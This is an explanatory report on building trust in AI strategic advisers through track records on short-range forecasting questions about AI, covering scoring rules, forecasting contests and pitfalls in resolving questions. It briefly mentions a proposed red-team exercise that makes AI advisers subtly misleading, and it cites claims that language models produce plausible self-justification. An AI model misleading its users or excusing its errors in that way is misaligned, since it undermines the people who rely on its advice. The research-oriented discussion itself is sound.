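# Track records for AI strategic advisers from fast-resolving questions about AI progress

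## What is a track record for an AI strategic adviser?

An AI strategic adviser is an AI system asked to recommend a course of action on AI strategy or policy, such as whether a government should license large training runs or whether a company should hold back a new model. Its track record is the set of its past forecasts, with their scores, on questions that have resolved. A question resolves when the outcome is clear and a rule fixed in advance settles what counts as a yes. Some researchers have proposed that people check this record before deciding how far to trust the system's advice. The method comes from forecasting tournaments, in which competitors assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. It is appealing here because almost nobody can score strategic advice directly.

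A case from 2026 illustrates the difficulty. The blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and its rival Preseen's gave 2.2%, he reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The forecasts were unwelcome because his movement had just put its money and energy into getting that treaty. He stayed hopeful anyway because he thought the question was probably outside what such systems are good at.

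Suppose a donor to that movement asks an adviser whether to fund the treaty campaign or safety research. The adviser recommends research, the donor agrees, and ten years later there is no treaty. The donor learns almost nothing about the advice from this, because most people expected no treaty either way. If there is a treaty, funding the campaign might have brought it sooner, or a clumsy campaign might have put the negotiators off. To grade the recommendation, the donor would have to know what would have happened if the money had gone to the campaign.

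*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) points out that "history only unfolds once". A psychiatrist can learn from thousands of patients, but an analyst of the Syrian civil war has only one case to observe. Policymakers therefore use their favourite causal theories to imagine what would have happened otherwise.

Advisers can also make excuses when things go badly. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual ones: the event almost happened, it will happen yet, or the adviser only said that it "might" happen, which can mean any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) observes that large language models, like experts, are good at plausible self-justification. Wei Dai argues in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a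 Safety Approach* that high-level strategy, like philosophy, gets little or no feedback from reality and depends on human evaluation. Without some other check, strategic advice is therefore judged by whether the reader finds it convincing.

### The proposal

The alternative is to test the adviser on questions about AI that resolve within months, such as whether any model will exceed a certain score on a certain benchmark by June, or whether a parliament will pass a particular bill before the summer recess. The adviser gives a probability for each question, and decision-makers look at how well it scored before deciding whether to follow its unscorable recommendations.

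Lukas Finnveden made the general case for track records in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Part of his argument is that AI systems that begin forecasting early build up a record that people can consult later, when they need to judge whether the systems are trustworthy. He also suggests using forecasts over one to twelve months as a "lab" for longer ones. He expects no ground truth to train on beyond a year, so developers would have to learn from the shorter questions which kinds of argument tend to produce accurate forecasts, then apply those lessons to the longer ones. He wants the lessons in a form that people can read (such as "arguments from analogy work poorly") because if an enormous prompt works for reasons nobody understands, people can't tell whether it will keep working. He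 also suggests that a red team make some of the AI systems as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether the people taking their advice notice.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) states the idea most plainly, in a passage on AI tools that generate scenarios. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, but over time the record on the parts that do resolve "could inform trust in the parts that don't."

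*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers handing over work that humans cannot check, including strategic decisions. Forecasting is a useful test for this purpose because humans can check forecasts, and making good ones may take many of the same abilities as strategy. The test is most informative for a system that has not been trained on forecasting, since such training may teach skills that work only on forecasts.

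A similar worry applies to the harness, the software around a model that handles search and prompts and combines several forecasts. The specialised AI forecasters that Alexander describes are mostly general models inside a harness built for forecasting. If the adviser runs without that harness, the track record belongs to a different system.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* describes a quicker variant, in which developers would hold back all training data from after 2020 and check whether the system makes superhuman forecasts of what came next. This method, called backtesting, saves years of waiting, but information about the later period tends to leak in. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat the slower method as the gold standard, which is to ask questions that are still open, wait for them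 to resolve, and then score the forecasts.

None of these writers limits the questions to AI. One good reason to do so is that forecasting skill may be specific to a subject. Alexander defended his doubts about the 1% partly by noting that AI experts have out-forecast superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments) on the course of AI. If skill is specific in this way, a strong record on AI questions might have moved him more than a strong record on elections, which would not have settled the matter for him. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes something close to a test on AI questions, a "time capsule" of AI models' forecasts of future benchmark results. The models' forecasts differed notably for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields, especially when the test-taker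 may use tools. Such disagreement is helpful because forecasters who give the same number get the same score, which can't show who is the better forecaster.

Demand for ways to check AI advisers' advice is likely to grow if people use them as their advocates hope. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines every government consulting them about whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Goldhaber also lists one reason for scepticism, among others, that it may be too hard to confirm that the advice is wise.

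### How the scoring works

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. "Will the developer of any model report a score above 85% on benchmark X by 30 June?" is close, though someone still has to decide whether a score achieved with tools counts. "Will AI transform the economy?" doesn't qualify because it has no deadline or source.

The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

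Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose an adviser believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. Its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (*q* − *p*)² reaches its minimum, zero, only at *q* = *p*.

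For the log score, the expected value is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope in *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is below *p*, zero at *p* and negative above it, so the honest report, *q* = *p*, again gives the highest expected score.

A rule that penalizes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property because it rewards exaggeration. If an adviser's actual estimate is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.42 if it reports 70% but only 0.30 if it reports 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

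Here are two advisers, A and B, on three invented questions, all with a deadline of 30 June. The forecasts are probabilities of "yes".

| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | A's Brier | A's log | B's forecast | B's Brier | B's log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model passes 85% on benchmark X | yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | −0.051 | 0.60 | 0.1600 | −0.511 |
| Company Y publishes the weights of its best model | no | 0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.051 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | −0.511 |
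| Parliament Z votes to license large training runs | yes | 0.05 | 0.9025 | −2.996 | 0.20 | 0.6400 | −1.609 |
| Mean | | | 0.3025 | −1.033 | | 0.3200 | −0.877 |

A is ahead on the Brier score and B is ahead on the log score. The vote in parliament surprised both of them, but A had nearly ruled it out. The Brier score on a single question can't exceed 1, so A's score on the vote is only about 0.26 worse than B's, and A's sharper forecasts on the other two questions more than make up for it. The log score depends on ratios, and A gave the vote a quarter of the probability that B did. That makes A's log score on the vote worse by ln 4, or about 1.39, and A makes up only 0.92 on the other questions. If A had said 0%, its log score would have been minus infinity. Someone who mostly fears being surprised by policy has reason to prefer the log score and therefore to hire B.

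A forecaster who answered 50% on all three questions would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, better than both advisers on both rules. The advisers did worse because one of the three outcomes was a surprise, and a record this short can't show whether either adviser has any skill.

A baseline is a simple forecast that a skilled forecaster should beat, and the shrug is about the weakest one. For AI questions, the natural baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". If scores on a benchmark have climbed steadily for two years, extending the trend may predict future scores very well, and an adviser that only matches that forecast has not added anything.

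Calibration is a different property. It is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated adviser says 70%, the event happens about seven times in ten. Calibration is useful but not enough. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes". An adviser that answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another answers 10% on fifty questions, of which five resolve "yes", and 50% on the other fifty, of which 25 do. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.17, which is lower, and so better, because it can tell likelier events from less likely ones. Paleka and colleagues warn that judging forecasters by calibration can even penalise useful forecasting.

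### Where the method comes from

Testing an adviser on something checkable is an old idea. *Compromising improves forecasting* opens with Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, who sent envoys to ask seven oracles what he would be doing 100 days after they left. The oracle at Delphi correctly answered that he was making a stew of lamb and tortoise.

The modern version began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about the most basic facts of the cold war and started collecting predictions he could later check. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above that, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*. The project ran for almost 20 years and gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and struggled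 to beat even simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues later cautioned that the study did not measure the best the experts could do, because he had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers.

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting hundreds of events. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Most questions resolved within 12 months, and according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, these near dates made it possible for IARPA to check the forecasts.

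Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. Each year the project also moved the top 2% of its volunteers into elite teams, the original superforecasters. Their accuracy carried over from one year to the next, although some experts the project consulted had expected them to fall back towards the average, as lucky winners do. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone who wants to rely on a track record.

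Tetlock and colleagues argued that if the advocates of one policy keep giving more accurate probabilities than the advocates of another, the less accurate side comes under pressure to rethink. The proposal for AI advisers applies the same reasoning to AI systems. Harford reports, with several caveats, figures showing that the best systems were roughly level with superforecasters on one index by October 2026. But the IARPA tournament scored only forecasts. It did not test whether superforecasters could give good advice, such as what Turkey's allies should do about Ocalan.

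### Three inferences

To get from a column of scores to trust in a recommendation, a user has to make three inferences.

One inference is from the adviser's scores to its skill on AI questions, but the adviser may have been lucky, copied a prediction market, or been given easy questions. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the system that earned the record may not be the one now giving advice. The human tournaments did not have this problem, because the superforecasters were the same people from one year to the next.

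Another inference is that skill on questions that resolve in months carries over to sound views about years and decades. Finnveden's "lab" depends on this inference, which has some support, since finding relevant precedents and weighing evidence honestly should help at any range. But Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the short term and may be a bad one for the long term, and that forecasters who have absorbed it from experience may not know where their intuition came from. Scores will not expose the error in time. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives very long-run forecasts as an example of a case where the truth is well defined but hard to get at.

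The remaining inference is from sound views to good advice. Croesus made this inference when, according to Herodotus, he asked the oracle at Delphi whether he should attack Persia, after it had passed his test. The oracle replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire. The donor with money for a treaty campaign has a similar problem. Even if 1% is exactly the right probability for the treaty, the donor still needs to know how much the campaign would raise that probability, what a treaty would be worth, and what the same money would do elsewhere.

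## How good are AI systems at forecasting in general?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-range questions about elections, wars, prices, sport and other things in the news. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench and FutureEval, two ongoing contests in which AI systems and skilled humans give probabilities for future events. In both, the remaining gap is too small to tell from luck. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but he excludes conditional questions and questions about AI progress.

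### Why the questions have to be open

Backtesting would be quicker than waiting for open questions to resolve, but the answers can leak to the system in several ways.

Paleka and colleagues describe a leak that doesn't require search. A backtest can only use questions whose answers are already known. Suppose one asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer can't be settled as "no" until 2040, so if the tester already has an answer, it must be "yes". A system that works this out can get a perfect score without knowing anything about aliens. Ordinary questions have the same flaw whenever their deadline is later than the day of the test.

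They also describe how search can leak answers. Forecasting systems need to read the news, so the tester limits searches to pages from before the question opened. But websites edit old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages partly by what people have found important since. For example, if a small bank failed in March, a search limited to February may put an obscure article doubting the bank at the top, because thousands of people linked to it after the failure.

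Testing a model on events later than its training data prevents it from remembering the outcomes, but its search results can still reveal them. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting site Metaculus of eleven of its own analyses, gives date-limited searches that leak later information as one reason to doubt earlier backtests in which AI forecast as well as humans.

A question that hasn't resolved yet has no answer that could leak to the AI system, but nobody can rerun the test later under the same conditions, because the answer will be online by then.

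### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public data series. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives examples such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a coming month, and whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record.

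The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. People on these sites bet on events or estimate their chances, so each question already has a crowd probability, usually called the market price. In the main contest, the institute shows entrants the market price from about ten days before forecasts are due.

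The superforecasters answered in July 2024, and today's systems answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would partly reflect which group had the easier set. The institute therefore corrects for difficulty, which on a market question means subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market price was 90% and the event did not happen. The market scores 0.81 and a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64. The forecaster's adjusted score is −0.17, which is very good even though the raw score looks poor.

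Dataset questions have no price to subtract, so the institute fits a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and estimates all the effects together. AI models that answered both older and newer questions make scores on the two sets comparable. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so it can be compared with them only through these other models.

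In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model, had 0.101 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark outright by 2028.

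AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters a few months earlier than the trend line implied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems matched the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model read their reasoning and produce the final forecast.

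The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. If they are, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.41). For entries from the AI developers xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. These results can't prove equal accuracy, because a system slightly less accurate than the superforecasters would often produce them too. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

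On market questions alone, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. The institute cares about this because market questions more often require judgment about one-off events, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up numbers and working out base rates. AI systems had already caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 submissions were above the superforecasters on a preliminary board that covers only dataset questions, but rankings on that board can change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters there in March, and only one still was by mid-April.

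The institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026. No results seem to have come out by early December, and Alexander was still citing the July comparison on 19 November.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, published *Not So Fast* eight days after the parity claim. Its main complaint is that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline still dates from July 2024.

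ForecastBench's human baseline is a small snapshot that is hard to connect to the present. That is a bigger problem than its age, which isn't unfair in itself if human skill has not changed much in two years. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters, who all made their forecasts on a single day. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, yet these make up half of the humans' overall score.

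Another objection is that developers can build and tune their systems specifically for the dataset questions, because the institute has published its templates and data sources, while the superforecasters answered without such preparation. Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are much better. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Those can be settled by checking a sports database or a climate record.

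The company also objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone, with many questions and little time. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question. A basic job for a Good Judgment client uses at least 16, who discuss the question and update their forecasts as news comes in. In randomized trials in the Good Judgment Project, teams beat individuals, so superforecasters can probably do better than they did in the 2024 round.

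The institute does not seem to have answered these criticisms point by point, but it has addressed some of them in its own posts. It had already warned that the extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable over time, and the new superforecaster round should replace the old baseline. It has promised updated dataset questions, which would weaken the complaint about templates for a while, and questions that ask for quantiles instead of a single yes-or-no probability. It also tested the difficulty adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to Dominus, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

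The remaining issue is teams, which are not on the institute's list of planned changes. Good Judgment complains that another round like the last one would only start the process over.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus's contest, FutureEval, collects new human forecasts each time and lets the humans work together. In spring 2026 it had 173 AI forecasters (bots) and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), chosen by Metaculus for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them.

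Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the Pros had not answered and taking the top ten. Picking the ten bots that did best on the questions both groups answered would have counted their luck on those questions as skill. Metaculus then combined the forecasts within each team, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two results.

The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the team of human Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70% and the bots gave it about 57%, the score is −20.

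| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. A gap of 0.26 is tiny, about the difference between 70% and 69.8%. The two-sided p-value is 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this big would appear in more than nine seasons out of ten. The interval in the last row is derived approximately from that p-value. The bots' gap was closer to zero in summer than in spring, but its interval is wider, and the change between the two seasons could easily be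 due to chance (p = 0.784). Nearly all of the catching up happened between mid-2025 and early 2026.

In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the claim that the Pros led "by a large margin" in every contest. That matched the results from 2024 and 2025. In the spring results, published on 2 September, the Pros still led but only narrowly, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

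The −0.26 is the score of a team of ten bots, which matters to someone choosing a single adviser. Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining bots helps only if the bots are good, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

The harness, meaning the software that runs searches, prompts the model and combines its answers, matters more than it used to. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run a search, give a model one fixed prompt of about 30 lines, and combine five answers. The best of these ranked first in early 2025, second the following season, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026, as other developers learned to get more out of the same models. The model still matters, too. In all eight pairs, the bot whose model was set to reason for longer beat an otherwise identical bot on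 the standard setting. Alexander estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialized systems.

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, in which humans and bots compete as individuals on about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans came first and second and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. One of Metaculus's simple bots was 33rd of 1,130, but that rank overstates its performance because most participants answer only a few of the questions. It was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*.

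The bots did better in the summer. On 20 August, with the Cup still running, they held first place and five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans. He still considers the Cup more like an exhibition than a strict head-to-head match. With only fifty questions, luck can strongly affect the rankings, and partway through the summer only two humans and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. Metaculus will close the autumn Cup on 1 January 2027, so it has no winner yet.

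AI might not progress much beyond parity with humans at forecasting. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two sceptics of near-term superintelligence, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events. Alexander disagrees with them on most things but admits that he has found no decisive refutation of this. The 2026 results are consistent with their view, but also with a trend in which AI soon surpasses the best humans. Alexander expects the question to be settled in the next year or two.

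### Copying the market price

A system can score well on market questions by repeating the price it has been shown, because market prices are fairly accurate. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was doing almost exactly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. It scored highest on the market questions, ahead of several newer models.

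Dominus has calculated the score a system would get by only copying market prices. ForecastBench now publishes its scores as a Brier Index, which is (1 − √*B*) × 100. On market questions, *B* is the forecaster's adjusted score plus the market's average Brier score, which returns the result to the usual Brier scale. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. On 11 August 2026, the market's average Brier score was 0.0769, using prices from the day forecasts were due. The older prices that entrants saw scored 0.0076 worse. A program that submitted those prices unchanged would have had *B* = 0.0845 and an index of 70.9.

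Dominus calls this the copier line. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below it. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The institute's own plain models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even with the price, the median model would have scored higher by copying it.

This is one analyst's calculation, but the averages that Dominus gives do produce 70.9, and they also reproduce the superforecasters' published 75.6. Of 527 forecasters, 437 did significantly worse than the market before a correction for running so many tests and 442 did after it, although such corrections normally reduce the number of significant results. The number probably rose because the uncorrected count used a cutoff of 2.5% in one direction. The correction's cutoff depends on the number of significant results, and with 442 of them it is 5% ×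 442/527, or about 4.2%, which is less strict.

No forecaster significantly beat the market price after the correction. Without it, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did. Dominus accepts both uncorrected results because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis began. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but too generous to Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for already ranking first, partly based on the same questions.

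The improvement over the market price is small. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, a difference of 0.0173. For Cassi's system the difference was 0.0220. Improvements of this size are equivalent to forecasting 73% or 74%, instead of the market's 70%, for an event that then happens. There is often little room to beat the market, since half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%.

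Dominus also found that the superforecasters' market score on the index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The score fell because the pool of questions had become harder, and the formula adds the pool's average difficulty back in. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecaster.

An AI system's stated reasons are better evidence that it copied the market price than a forecast close to that price, because a good forecaster working independently will often end up near it too. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. In its rationale for one meeting, the system reported relying heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better, and in one case they stayed at 100% for a rate cut in September 2025 while the market was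 in the low 90s. However, the test was a backtest, and forecasters who habitually say 100% look very good only until one of those forecasts is wrong.

Ranking systems by how much information their forecasts add to the market price would be useful, but it is hard to do reliably. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint from June 2026, tried a statistic designed to measure this, but the ranking changed a great deal across random halves of the questions. The statistic's reliability was 0.22, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary Brier score.

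Some AI systems do make money by betting against wrong prices. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is compatible with the ForecastBench figures, because a contest entrant has to answer every question, while a trader can skip the thousands of prices that look about right and bet only on the few that look wrong.

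Copying a market price is harmless if the user only wants to know the chance of a rate cut, and consulting the market is good practice. But a donor deciding whether to fund a treaty campaign probably can't look up a market price for how much the campaign would help. The adviser has to reach its own view, and its scores on questions where it was given no market price and couldn't find one are better evidence of how well it can do that.

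## Which events in AI development can be asked about and scored?

An adviser can build a track record on AI only if people keep asking questions that resolve soon and someone publishes the answers. Forecasting sites now have questions about benchmark scores, model releases, data centres, company revenue, incidents, votes and regulation. How long an answer takes and how far people should trust it depend heavily on who publishes it.

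### The main kinds of question

Benchmark results are the easiest to ask about and score because they are numbers. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is about Humanity's Last Exam and runs for a little over ten months. The deciding score comes from the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create the exam, so a score in a developer's announcement doesn't count by itself. Testing can lag behind releases. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* depends on tests by METR, a group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, and stays open for two months after the last eligible release date.

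Questions about model releases can resolve faster. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened in late February and resolved "yes" on 8 August, just over five months later. The company's announcement settles such a question, but the company also chooses the model's name. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* could resolve "yes" only if OpenAI's staff consistently called the model GPT-6, so it would have resolved "no" if OpenAI had released the same model under another name.

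The usual source for data centres is Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier data center* (2025) runs for a year and uses Epoch's figures, which are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, analysts measure cooling equipment in satellite and aerial images and work out the power from that, and a whole facility's power is about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest operating site has about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, which implies roughly 1,350 for the facility. If a question asks whether any site has passed 1,200 megawatts without specifying computing or facility power, either answer is defensible.

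Revenue questions typically take about a year to resolve. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked what the combined annualised revenue (monthly revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be a year later. The answer had to come from public reports of the companies' revenue. After xAI bought the social network X, the organisers also had to estimate how much of xAI's revenue came from AI.

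Incident counts are available sooner, but they are less reliable. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) covered the OECD's count of health care incidents from February to May 2026. The OECD builds its count from news articles, so a rise can mean more harm or more reporting. Counts can also change later. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that another source, the AI Incident Database, keeps updating its figures for past years. A question therefore has to specify the date for checking the count.

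Questions about votes have the clearest answers. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* concerned a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation that a House committee had put into a budget bill. Congress keeps official records, and the market resolved "no" two days after the deadline. Laws that nobody has drafted yet are harder to ask about. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* lists what counts as regulating AI (binding standards, prohibited uses) and what doesn't (funding, study committees), but leaves the organisers to settle other cases by the "spirit" of the criteria.

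For questions about regulation, a deadline set by the question is more secure than one set by a law, which may be changed. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) set its own deadline, covering whether judges would block any part of California's law on frontier AI within nine and a half months. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes a European Commission proposal to amend the EU's AI Act amid delays in naming national authorities and publishing technical standards. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates*, the Commission wanted to delay the rules for one group of high-risk systems until those standards were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A question about how many firms comply on the original date is no longer useful if that date changes.

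### How good questions go wrong

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that included AI Digest's revenue question. The organisers wrote long, careful rules, but several questions still went wrong within the year.

One group of questions was about whether risk ratings would rise under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework and dropped "persuasion" as a category, so the question about persuasion was never answered. OpenAI also changed the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so the answer to that question depended on whether the new category was close enough to the old one. In May Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark both questions "ambiguous", but Epoch AI reports that the second was marked "yes" in the final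 results. Someone who had given the median forecast of 30% therefore got a Brier score of 0.49 on it instead of no score.

OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, had a major update in July 2025, while people were forecasting scores on it. The update altered most of the tasks, and scores on the old version stopped appearing. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a trader compared two systems that had taken both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 26–28% on the old version to about 36% on the new one, while the score of OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from 36% to about 31%, so no fixed correction would turn new scores into old ones. Eli Lifland, who had to settle the question, considered estimating the old-version score or voiding the question.

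The new scores counted, but it was still unclear which was the highest. Epoch AI first published 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. One trader had noticed that the leaderboard's default view showed only one class of system, which may explain the lower figure. On Manifold, where people bet on ranges, the correction changed the answer from "60–70%" to "70–80%". The students who had tried the original tasks completed 72.4% of them. If the question had been whether AI would match that figure, the correction would have changed the answer from "no" to "yes".

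RE-Bench scores AI on seven machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution. The question specified all seven problems, but it was settled by a score of 1.13 that covered only five. The estimated highest possible scores on the seven range from 1.25 to 2.53, with an average of 1.82. The average falls to 1.54 without the two highest and rises to 2.03 without the two lowest, so the choice of problems could easily matter more than a year's difference between two good forecasters. The 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

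Question writers have learned to plan for some of this. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* lets the resolver adjust the scores, or call the question ambiguous, if Epoch changes what the scores mean. Other questions use a rule that leaves no discretion. Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* describes a market that settled ties by alphabetical order. That rule is clear, but in a tie it would score an adviser on something unrelated to AI progress. Allowing discretion, however, means trusting the person who exercises it. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland was in charge of resolutions in the 2025 survey and also chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

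### When the company publishes its own result

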